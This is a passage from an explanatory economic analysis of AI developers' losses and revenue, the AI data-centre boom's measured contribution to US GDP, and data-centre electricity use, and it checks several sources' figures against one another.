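Fairly small changes would have turned that loss into a profit. The quarter's price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic slightly more than the loss, although some customers would have bought less at the old prices. Saving 12% of the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term compute would also have produced a profit. Anthropic is close enough to breaking even that its result in any one quarter depends on how well it has predicted demand.

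OpenAI spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter. Its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, was $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, The Next Web reported in November 2026. Together the two developers had $27 billion of revenue and lost about $11.5 billion, so about 30% of what they spent came from investors or cash reserves.

Much of this spending is on research, and people disagree about how to count it. Anthropic spent less than 18% of its revenue on computing for customers in the first half of 2026. An optimist can conclude that the business is very profitable, that the losses come from choosing to invest in better models, and that Anthropic would report a huge profit if it stopped training them.

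Any profit a developer made by stopping training probably would not last long. Anthropic's customers mostly buy its newest models, so a developer without new ones could soon lose most of its sales to rivals. Research therefore seems closer to a recurring cost, like a shop's spending on new stock, than to a one-time investment. It would become a smaller burden if revenue kept growing and training costs did not, but competition has so far pushed both up together.

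### Storm's case that the gap will not close

The economist Servaas Storm argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (2025), a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, that more than $5 trillion of planned data centres cannot pay off. He expects customers to pay little for general-purpose language models, Chinese competition to push prices down, and the cost of answering queries to keep rising. He also expects companies to borrow heavily against chips that go out of date within two or three years, and shortages of workers, power connections and materials to delay construction. But he thinks cheaper AI tools for particular fields will probably pay for themselves.

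Storm cites a calculation by the investor Tomasz Tunguz that OpenAI's planned $1.4 trillion of infrastructure would require its revenue to rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $983 billion in 2030, or by a factor of about 2.4 every year. OpenAI is on course for about $35 billion in 2026, 2.7 times its 2025 revenue, so it has kept up for one year. Its revenue would then have to grow by a factor of 2.3 in each of the next four years, and it did not grow between September and November.

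For the industry as a whole, Storm relies on Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), which estimated that AI companies would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short. To reach $2 trillion, end-user revenue would have to grow about 84% a year for four years from its June 2026 level. That is slower than its recent growth, but few industries of this size have grown that fast for that long. A year later, Bain still thought the money would be hard to find. *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026) argues that productivity gains alone will not justify the investment and that AI must create new sources of growth.

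Storm also cites a lower estimate from JPMorgan, which calculated that the industry would need $650 billion a year indefinitely to earn 10% on its investments up to 2030. This seems too low for equipment that wears out, because 10% of $6.5 trillion is already $650 billion, which would leave nothing to replace the chips. Under the five-year assumption in the illustration, $6.5 trillion of data centres would need about $1.3 trillion a year before running costs.

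Storm's evidence about current revenue is much weaker than his case about future needs. He writes that 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 4 million people, pay for it, but 5% of 800 million is 40 million. At $20 a month, 40 million subscribers would pay $9.6 billion a year, most of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, rather than the roughly $1 billion his figure implies. This undermines his claim that OpenAI has little paid demand from outside the AI industry.

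Storm also relies on an estimate by Zitron that OpenAI spent $12.4 billion serving customers through Microsoft's cloud over seven quarters, against revenue of at least $6.8 billion. He concludes that revenue would cover these costs "approximately never". But that minimum was far below OpenAI's actual revenue. OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, so even half of 2025's revenue would bring the total for the period above $10 billion.

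His argument about rising costs has a similar weakness. A typical business query used about 220 tokens in 2021 and 22,000 in 2025, while the price of a token fell by about 98% between late 2022 and August 2025. By these figures, the cost of a query roughly doubled. That hurts a developer that charges a flat monthly fee, but customers who pay by the token also pay for the longer answers. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging for usage in this way, and its total revenue is several times what it spends on computing for customers.

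Even Storm's figures for chip rents do not clearly support him. He reports that an H100 costing about $25,000 can earn between $27,000 and $70,000 over three years. To give its owner a 10% return in that time, the chip has to earn about $30,000, plus its share of the cost of power and buildings. The owner therefore loses money at the low end of Storm's range, but at the high end the chip pays for itself twice over, even if it is worthless after three years.

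Other parts of his forecast have been more accurate in 2026. Token prices fell sharply, and late deliveries held back Microsoft's data centres. OpenAI has also lost much more than it told its shareholders to expect. Storm cites a projection of $35 billion in total losses from 2025 to 2029, and OpenAI lost almost a third of that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though the two figures may define losses differently.

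### The case that revenue is catching up

In autumn 2025 OpenAI projected revenue of $30 billion for 2026, and Anthropic expected a little over $15 billion. Many sceptics thought such large companies could not grow so fast. Early in 2026 the journalist Timothy Lee pointed out in Understanding AI's *It still doesn't look like there's an AI bubble* that Anthropic's run rate had already reached $19 billion. Results since then have strengthened his case. OpenAI should finish the year with about $35 billion and Anthropic with about $50 billion, for a total nearly twice what they projected.

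This is good evidence that demand was real, but weaker evidence that the investments will pay off, because spending also exceeded expectations. When the developers made those projections, the four largest hyperscalers expected to spend about $380 billion in 2025. They spent $416 billion and planned to spend far more in 2026.

The most favourable measure of the gap comes from Exponential View's *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, where Warren and Gildea (2026) estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. This is a better comparison than Azhar's earlier ratio because it spreads costs over time and leaves out data centres that have not opened. But infrastructure revenue presumably includes what developers pay cloud companies, and some of that money comes from the developers' investors. Data centre owners can therefore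 cover their costs while the developers renting from them lose billions.

Warren and Gildea also calculate that revenue must grow 64% a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. That would multiply revenue by 2.7 over the two years. Since revenue is now 1.43 times costs, yearly costs must be on course to nearly quadruple. The required growth looks achievable given the industry's recent record, and companies could still cut costs by cancelling orders for undelivered chips. But if growth stalled again, as OpenAI's did in the autumn, the 64% rate would quickly become unachievable.

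Investors might not wait that long. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A special-purpose company borrows the money in stages, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the rent to repay the lenders.

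Broadcom, which profits when developers use more TPUs, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't protect is repaid last and pays 8.5%.

The unprotected part is more informative because its lenders depend on Anthropic's rent and on what the chips would sell for if Anthropic defaulted. If they expected to recover half their money after a default, the extra 2.75 percentage points of interest would compensate them for a default risk of about 5.5% a year, or roughly one in four over five years. This estimate is rough, since lenders also want extra interest for bearing uncertainty, but it suggests that they saw default as a serious possibility, though not the likely outcome.

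Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data-centre sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack will rent the sites and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, the interest rate on the debt is 7.75%, even with Google's support.

These loans also allow a check on what computing costs. If Anthropic's rent repays the chip debt over five years at about 6%, the rent comes to roughly $8 million a year per megawatt. Repaying the building debt over ten years at Lake Mariner's rate adds about $1.6 million. The total of nearly $10 million excludes electricity and the operators' profits, so it is consistent with the range of $10–15 million in *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (Tunguz, 2026). The same source puts Anthropic's revenue as high as $50 million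 per megawatt, but that figure applies to the most profitable computing for customers. Research computing also uses megawatts and brings in no direct revenue.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on developers' growth, and its evidence supports this for the first half of 2026. But borrowing only gives developers more time for their revenue to catch up with their spending, and most of the lenders were relying on Broadcom or Google as well as Anthropic.

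By the end of November, investors had decided that capital spending was unsustainable and were withdrawing money, Cahn wrote in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026), although he thought AI had never been stronger. Models had recently become good at chip design and hardware engineering, among other things. Cahn had argued earlier, in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, that only artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) could justify the largest proposed data centres. By July 2026 he thought coding tools offered a clearer way to earn money from data centres than any he had seen when he began his calculations in 2023.

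Cahn is especially worried about start-ups. When funding became scarce in 2022, software companies survived by cutting staff, because their products cost little to run. Most AI start-ups have few staff to cut and spend nearly all their money on computing. If funding becomes scarce again, they will have to sell shares at much lower prices or go bankrupt. Because start-ups are also some of the heaviest buyers of AI, a fall in the market could reduce developers' revenue just as the new data centres open.

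## Does the construction boom itself show economic transformation?

Building a data centre raises measured output even if the centre later loses money. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period, including new data centres and their servers. Statisticians value a data centre at cost and count it as the work takes place, whether or not it later proves useful. The boom can therefore speed up American growth for years before AI makes any other business more productive.

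### What a data centre adds to GDP

The most common way to calculate GDP is to add up final spending and subtract imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre, including $60 on imported servers. Investment rises by $100 and imports by $60, so GDP rises by $40, the part produced by American builders and suppliers. Subtracting imports only removes the $60 of foreign production that the investment figure already includes.

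Growth measures how much GDP changes from one year to the next. The table shows data-centre construction over four years, with imports making up 60% of the cost in each year.

| Year | Spending | Imports | Added to that year's GDP | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $60 | $40 | +$40 |
| 2 | $150 | $90 | $60 | +$20 |
| 3 | $150 | $90 | $60 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$60 |

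In year 3, construction is still at its peak but adds nothing to growth, because it adds to growth only when companies build more than they did the year before. If hyperscaler capex levels off after 2027, as analysts forecast, construction will add almost nothing to growth from 2028, even though spending will be at or near a record.

GDP also doesn't subtract wear on equipment. A company that replaces a $100 server every five years adds to investment each time, although it never has more than one server. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) expect AI to raise net income much less than gross income over the long run because its hardware needs replacing so often.

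### Payments for AI services

A household's $20 chatbot subscription counts directly towards GDP as consumption. A law firm's payment for an AI tool is not counted directly, because the tool is an intermediate input, something a business uses up in making what it sells. The price of the final product already includes the cost of such inputs.

Suppose a law firm writes 100 wills a year for households at $500 each, which adds $50,000 to GDP. It then buys an American AI tool for $1,000. If it still writes 100 wills, they still add $50,000 to GDP, although $1,000 of that now comes from the toolmaker's work. If the tool lets the same lawyers write 120 wills, GDP rises by $10,000. The tool's usefulness shows up in GDP only through what the firm produces with it.

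Some sales of computing do count directly towards GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues list government purchases and exports, such as a foreign firm's use of an American data centre. They also include the computing that OpenAI rents to train a model, if the accounts record it as research and development (R&D), which counts as investment. Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on R&D, so much of that money probably counts as investment too, whether or not anyone buys the resulting models.

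### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists use broader categories that include it. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy start with American investment in information-processing equipment and software, which includes servers but also office computers and ordinary business software. They then subtract imports of computers and related parts. This lowers the investment's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3.

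*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, used a wider definition. According to the Richmond Fed, it covers information-processing equipment, software, R&D and data-centre construction. Peerlabs' *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* (2026) reports that these four categories added 0.97 percentage points to growth over the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 0.81 for information technology in 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom. Neither figure subtracts imports. The United States made more of its own computers in 2000, so the comparison probably overstates the current boom's relative contribution to growth.

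*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), estimates AI's contribution by combining spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting part of net computer imports. It doesn't subtract all of them because households buy some imported computers. It assumes that businesses' share of computer imports equals capital goods' share of all capital and consumer goods imports. If that share is 60%, it subtracts about 60% of net computer imports. Businesses probably buy a larger share than that during a server boom, so the method is likely to subtract too little and overstate AI's contribution.

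The table shows contributions in percentage points. Growth is at an annual rate, meaning the quarter's growth scaled up to a year. The Federal Reserve Board figures come from Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

| Period | Estimate | Before imports | After imports | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | above 1 | 0.3 | −0.6% |
| April–June 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | – | 0.6 | 3.8% |
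| July–September 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | – | 0.2 | 4.3% |
| January–September 2025 | Rubinton and Patro | 0.97 | – | 2.5% |
| October–December 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.2% |
| January–March 2026 | Soto and colleagues | about 1.2 | 0.73 | 2.1% |

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the net contribution was about 20% of growth over the first nine months of 2025, though their quarterly figures give a share closer to 15%. The research firm Pantheon had a similar result, attributing 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% average growth to AI-related sectors, according to Fortune (2026). Consumer spending contributed 4.5 points over the three quarters, about four times as much as technology investment net of imports. AI investment was therefore an important source of growth in 2025, but not the main one.

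Carpinelli and colleagues also measured growth by adding up what each industry produced, which counts the output of existing data centres as well as new investment. By this method, technology industries accounted for about 40% of growth in the first half of 2025. But those industries include computer consulting and much other work that has little to do with AI.

### From "basically zero" to 92%

The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the growth in American demand in the first half of 2025. TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* reports that Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to that year's growth. Much of the gap arises because Hatzius subtracts imports and Furman's figure does not. TechRadar puts imported parts at about 75% of the cost of a data centre, so every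 $100 spent on one adds only about $25 to GDP.

The estimate also depends on which categories are counted. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, Knightley calculated that technology accounted for 50% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, counting all information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction. Leaving out items such as photocopiers and medical instruments lowered the share to 44%, and subtracting net imports reduced it to 36%. Knightley puts AI's share at about a third, because some of the remaining investment is unrelated to AI. Capital Economics also attributes about a third of the past year's growth to AI.

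AI investment's share of growth can also rise simply because the rest of the economy is weak. In the last quarter of 2025, AI investment contributed 0.14 percentage points to growth after subtracting imports, which was 70% of the total because the economy grew by 0.2%. In the next quarter it contributed five times as much, but its share was only 35% because the economy grew by 2.1%. Before subtracting imports, the share for late 2025 would be 375%. Contributions in percentage points are easier to compare than shares, particularly when growth is close to zero.

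Official statistics may also understate AI's contribution to GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may treat some servers as intermediate inputs instead of investment. If statisticians did this with all $60 of servers in the earlier example, they would record $40 of investment and $60 of imports, so a data centre that added $40 to GDP would appear to reduce it by $20. The accounts may also miss some of the income that American chip designers earn from chips made abroad.

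Even if measured perfectly, the share would not show how much slower the economy would have grown without AI. Platypus Economics points out that without AI, the workers and money would have gone elsewhere, and interest rates and electricity prices might have been lower. Other business investment fell year on year for six straight quarters up to early 2026, and Knightley thinks technology spending displaced some of it. If so, the accounting share overstates AI's effect.

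Rising share prices have the opposite effect, making shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Knightley estimates that this adds consumer spending worth 0.44% of GDP. He attributes a $33 trillion rise in household wealth since late 2022 to AI, which overstates its effect, since share prices would probably have risen somewhat anyway. This extra spending doesn't require AI to be useful at work, and a fall in share prices could reverse it.

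### The third quarter of 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated that US GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter. In late November it raised the figure to 4.3%, nearly twice the second quarter's 2.2%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by software and AI construction.

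The software part is weaker evidence of a boom than it sounds because it mainly reflected new price data, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). Suppose businesses spent 10% more on software. If prices rose by 4%, they bought about 6% more software, but if prices did not rise, they bought 10% more. A lower estimate of inflation therefore raises measured growth even if spending is unchanged. Figures in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) show that growth for the whole economy was revised up by 0.6 points before adjusting for inflation, from 5.6% to 6.2%, and by 0.9 points after adjusting for it. About a third of the 0.9-point revision therefore came from lower estimated inflation.

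AI investment was still very strong. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman 2026, Associated Press) reports that spending on information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the first estimate. But trade took 3.21 percentage points off growth, according to *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛 2026). Imports of AI equipment account for only part of that, since the figure covers all goods and services and also reflects a fall in exports.

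In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton judged from the first estimate that AI's contribution was large, but more modest after subtracting imports. He identified the main change from the second quarter as a rise in inventories, goods that businesses had produced or bought but not yet sold. Consumer spending, about two-thirds of GDP, grew at 4.2% and so contributed almost 3 percentage points to GDP growth. The 4.3% GDP growth is therefore consistent with a large construction boom and strong consumer demand, neither of which requires AI to have made other businesses more productive.

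### Growth from building and growth from using

If companies stopped building data centres, GDP would immediately fall by the amount the construction had been adding. The output gained from using AI would not disappear when construction stopped. A law firm that uses AI to write 120 wills instead of 100 would keep writing 120. Someone would still have to replace worn-out chips, but that takes much less construction than a boom does.

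Carpinelli and colleagues expected that within months, sales of AI services would add as much to GDP as construction. They calculated that a rack of Nvidia servers costs $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6–10.1 million a year, so it pays for itself in about a year. They also assumed that final users, such as households, buy most AI services.

Both assumptions look too optimistic. The rents are list prices, and large customers pay much less. If a rack draws about 125 kilowatts, a megawatt powers eight racks, which would rent for at least $53 million a year at list prices. At the $10–15 million per megawatt that developers seem to pay, a rack takes roughly three to four years to pay for itself. Businesses also supply about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and many of their payments are for intermediate inputs. In June 2026, total end-user payments for AI, including those from businesses,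 were running at less than a quarter of the four largest hyperscalers' capex.

Evidence that using AI raises growth would come from the businesses that buy it. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity in industries with many tasks suited to AI, such as finance and professional services, pulls further ahead of productivity in industries such as construction and hospitality. So far, productivity has grown faster in the first group, but this pattern has been fairly steady over time, so AI probably did not cause it. Soto and colleagues conclude that the economy is still in a "buildout phase".

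Another sign would be faster growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional workers, hours and equipment do not explain. A new data centre counts as additional equipment, so building it does not raise this measure directly, but getting more output from the same staff and machines does. In its industry accounts, BEA (2026) estimates that total factor productivity grew by 0.60–0.66% a year on average over the periods it compares between 1997 and 2024. Growth that stayed well above that rate, especially after construction levelled off, would be strong evidence that people were using AI productively.

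The gains could also be real but hard to see. New technologies have often taken years to raise measured productivity. Soto and colleagues also note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If a law firm uses AI to write the same number of wills at half the price, its revenue halves. Unless the price data capture the whole cut, the statistics will show its output falling even though it hasn't changed.

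## What does data-centre electricity demand show?

Statisticians add the cost of a data centre to GDP even if its servers never run, but servers draw power only when they are installed and switched on.

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total it uses over time, measured in watt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion watt-hours. A one-gigawatt site that ran at full load for all 8,760 hours of a year would use:

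1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 TWh

Companies usually announce data-centre capacity in gigawatts, while official statistics give yearly consumption in terawatt-hours. A one-gigawatt site running at full load all year would use 8.76 TWh, but this is an upper limit because real sites rarely run at full load.

### Consumption and forecasts

The world's data centres used an estimated 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. That is an average draw of about 55 GW, or slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity.

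AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of specialised AI chips, used less than a third of this electricity. Their consumption grew by 50% in 2025, and the full report from the IEA (2026) forecasts that it will more than triple to about 465 TWh in 2030. This implies that they used at most about 150 TWh in 2025. Their share is only a rough estimate of AI's share, since ordinary data centres also run some AI.

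The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives the most detailed estimate for the United States. The table lists it alongside the IEA's figures. The AI-focused figures for 2024 and 2025 follow from the growth rates above.

| Data centres | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, all | 415 TWh | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
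| World, AI-focused | about 100 TWh | about 150 TWh | 465 TWh |
| United States, all | 192 TWh | – | 649 TWh (range 521–843) |

None of these figures is a meter reading. Both organisations start from shipments of servers and estimate how much electricity the servers use. In simplified form:

electricity use = servers × average power per server × 8,760 hours × PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy use of its computing equipment. A data centre with a PUE of 1.2 and 100,000 servers that draw an average of 6 kilowatts each uses about 6.3 TWh a year, including cooling.

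Average power is the hardest part to estimate. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030, AI servers answering users' requests will run at 20% of their computing capacity, and that an idle AI server draws 20% of its maximum power. Raising both assumptions to 30%, with the same number of servers, increases the 2030 forecast from 649 to 782 TWh. The difference is equal to a year's use by 15 one-gigawatt sites running at full load.

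The American and world forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Smith and colleagues expect American data centres to add 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030, while the IEA expects the whole world to add 535 TWh. If both were right, the United States would account for 85% of the growth, although it had less than half of the consumption in 2024. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that Smith and colleagues do not model shortages of grid power or changes in supply chains, whereas the IEA allows for such limits. The IEA reports waits of two to three years for transformers and around five years for gas turbines, and a shortage of memory chips that could last until at least late 2027.

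The IEA's forecast therefore seems the safer guide to the next few years. It implies that consumption by AI-focused sites will grow about 25% a year until 2030, half the 2025 rate.

### Two different 7% figures

The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* gives a higher US share than the laboratory's 4.7% for 2024, and the 7% figure looks too high. The United States used 4,195 TWh in 2025, according to Reuters (2026), and 7% of that is 294 TWh. That is about 100 TWh more than the laboratory's estimate for 2024, but data centres worldwide added only about 70 TWh in that time. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), by EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, gives a current US share of 4–5%.

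The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, also has a figure of about 7%, but for servers' share of commercial-sector electricity use in 2025, as CleanTechnica's *Data Center Server Energy Use Grows Across The Commercial Building Stock* (2026) reports. That is roughly 104 TWh, or 2.5% of all American electricity, and it excludes cooling.

Total electricity use is easier to measure because utilities meter what they sell, and its trend has clearly changed. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025) notes that American generation was roughly flat from 2010 to 2020. Generation grew by 2.7% in 2025, and the November edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts growth of 2.6% in 2026 and 1.2% in 2027. The Deep Dive reports an IEA finding that data centres caused about half of the growth in American demand in 2025. Worldwide,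 industry, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed more to growth in demand than data centres did, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026).

But the totals are too noisy to show AI's effect year by year. In July 2026 the EIA expected American consumption to grow by 3% in 2027, based on the figures in Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). In November it expected generation to grow by only 1.2%. The difference is about 75 TWh, as much as the world's data centres added to demand in 2025. The EIA attributes the slower growth mainly to the weather, since it expects households to use less air conditioning in a milder summer in 2027.

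### Requests to connect to the grid

Forecasts of a power crisis often rely on connection requests, which developers file with a utility or grid operator before they build. The IEA reports that requests from large users in Texas rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. About three-quarters of the 2024 requests were for data centres. Texas as a whole has never used more than 85 GW at once.

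At full load, 230 GW of data centres would use about 2,015 TWh a year, nearly half of all American electricity and more than four times what the world's data centres used in 2025. Britain's 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

Requests for grid connections exceed what developers will build partly because developers file duplicates. A connection can take five to ten years, so a developer that wants one site may apply to several utilities and build wherever it gets power first. If it asks three utilities for 1 GW each, the requests total 3 GW, but it will build only 1 GW. Each utility sees a genuine customer and may not know about the other two applications.

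Applying for a grid connection is also cheap compared with building. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its computers, at $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, or $40–50 billion for a one-gigawatt site. A developer that hasn't decided whether or where to build can easily afford several applications. Even developers that do build often ask for a larger connection than they need at first and add servers gradually.

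Utilities and regulators have begun to discount data centres' requests for power. In its 2025 long-term forecast, the Texas grid operator assumed that new data centres would use about half the power they had requested, because existing ones had used only about half of what they requested. A Texas law passed the same year requires large users to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state and pay at least $100,000 for an initial study.

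Charging for unused power has had a larger effect. AEP Ohio, a utility, started requiring new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they request for up to twelve years, whether or not they use it. Once developers had to commit money, their requests fell by more than half, from about 30 GW to 13 GW, though some of the lost demand may have been from real projects that moved to cheaper states.

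Other grid operators use readiness tests and deadlines, or connect projects in the order they become ready. Some offer data centres a quicker connection if they agree to use less power when the grid is short. After receiving requests for 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, Alberta's grid operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 GW.

Inflated requests can still end up in national forecasts, and an exaggerated national total can make the data centres' share look smaller. Smith and colleagues calculate that data centres will use 11.8% of American electricity in 2030. They take the national total, about 5,500 TWh, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which collects forecasts from grid planners. Consumption would have to grow by almost 8% a year for three years to reach that total from the 4,399 TWh that the EIA forecast in July for 2027. If it grew by 2%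 a year instead, the data centres' 649 TWh would be about 14% of the total.

### From contracts to running servers

A signed contract is stronger evidence than a request, especially if the developer must pay to cancel. But some contracts depend on power stations that do not exist yet. By the end of 2025, data-centre companies had agreements covering 45 GW from small modular reactors, a new type of nuclear plant, up from 25 GW a year earlier. The IEA expects the first of these projects to start operating only around 2030.

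Construction is even stronger evidence, because by then the developer has begun spending substantial amounts of money. The IEA used satellite images to check American data-centre projects designed to generate their own power from natural gas, and found that only about one-fifth had started clearing land or building.

| Evidence | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Connection request | More than 230 GW in Texas | The developer builds elsewhere or not at all |
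| Signed contract | 45 GW from small reactors | The supplier never delivers, or one side cancels |
| Construction | A Microsoft site in Wisconsin, planned at 2.3 GW | The site opens late or partly empty |
| Working capacity | An Anthropic–Amazon site in Indiana, about 1 GW | The servers are idle |
| Electricity used | 485 TWh worldwide in 2025 | The computing is worth little |

Forecasters start from different rows of this table. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) explains that EPRI starts with existing and announced construction projects and assumes how many of them developers will finish. EPRI's range for 2030 is 60% higher than in its previous forecast. The laboratory starts with the number of chips, which is harder to exaggerate because someone has to order and pay for them. Even so, its estimate of 192 TWh for 2024 was at the low end of its earlier range, mainly because it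 had since received lower figures for AI chip shipments.

### The largest sites from above

Satellite images offer a way to check data-centre capacity without relying on developers' announcements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, ranks the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of working capacity. Colossus 2 has about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene has about 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

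These figures cover only the computing equipment. Epoch AI's researchers sometimes infer a site's capacity from the cooling machinery visible on its roof or around it. When they know how many chips the site has, they use a more reliable method, multiplying that number by the server power per chip. They also use permits, company disclosures and, at some sites, drone or thermal images.

About 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's real capacity is probably between 740 and 1,450 MW. The order of the top three sites is therefore uncertain, but very large sites certainly exist and can draw power.

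The same data show that announced capacity far exceeds what is being built. OpenAI's Stargate programme has about 7 GW of planned capacity, according to Quartz (2026). Abilene, its largest working site, has about 12% of that, or about 16% if cooling adds 40% to its power use. Epoch AI lists future sites only when construction has started and completion is reasonably likely. The five largest would together have 9.1 GW of computing equipment when complete, mostly in 2028. Even with cooling and the many smaller sites that Epoch AI does not track, the total would be very small compared with the requests in Texas alone.

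Companies are building much less capacity than they have planned, but the sites under construction are growing quickly. New Carlisle is just over half its planned size and Colossus 2 is about three-fifths. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months.

### The 1999 forecast

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet already used 8% of American electricity. They put the share at 13% with other computing included, and thought it could reach half within a decade.

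Jonathan Koomey, then a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and his colleagues checked the calculation and found that the internet figure was about eight times too high. One mistake was assuming that a typical personal computer and its peripherals drew 1,000 watts, when real ones drew a fraction of that. The calculation multiplied this number by millions of computers, and nobody had metered the total. Later work at the laboratory estimated that all office computing, telephone equipment and electronics manufacturing together used about 3% of American electricity.

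Today's estimates also multiply numbers of machines by assumed power, but an eightfold error is no longer plausible. If the laboratory's estimate of 192 TWh were eight times too high, all American data centres would have used only 24 TWh in 2024. The three largest sites on Epoch AI's 2026 list could use that much in a year at full load, even before counting cooling. Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used about 110 TWh worldwide in 2024, according to the IEA. Most of that total comes from the companies' own reports, though the IEA had to estimate Amazon's share from its water use.

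Forecasts are more vulnerable. The *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report* (Shehabi, 2025) recounts that data-centre electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005, and that the laboratory's 2007 report raised the possibility of a second doubling by 2011. The starting figures were sound this time, but companies then moved much of their computing from inefficient server rooms to large cloud sites, and servers became more efficient. The laboratory later found that American data-centre consumption had grown by only about 4% between 2010 and 2014.

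The same could happen with AI, since energy per task is falling far faster than it did then. But AI's electricity use still grew by half in 2025, so new uses for AI have so far added more electricity use than efficiency gains have saved.

### What the electricity buys

Growth in electricity use shows that the spending is producing real data centres. The four largest hyperscalers' capex was $261 billion higher in 2025 than in 2023. At $45 billion per gigawatt, that increase would buy about 5.8 GW of AI data centres. The electricity use of AI-focused sites rose by about 50 TWh in 2025, an average of 5.7 GW. The two figures are this close partly by luck, because other companies also build data centres, servers do not always run at full load, and companies spend money before a site opens. But electricity use would have grown much less if most of the spending had been fictitious.

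The same figures are weak evidence of whether the computing is useful. A server drafting a contract for a law firm can draw as much power as one training a model that nobody will buy. The laboratory assumes that an idle AI server still uses 20–30% of its maximum power, so a data centre with many idle servers can still use a lot of electricity.

Outsiders cannot tell which tasks use most of the power. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI gave an average of 0.34 watt-hours for ChatGPT. The IEA calculates that ten billion requests a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use 3.6 TWh a year even at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour each. That is less than 1% of data-centre consumption.

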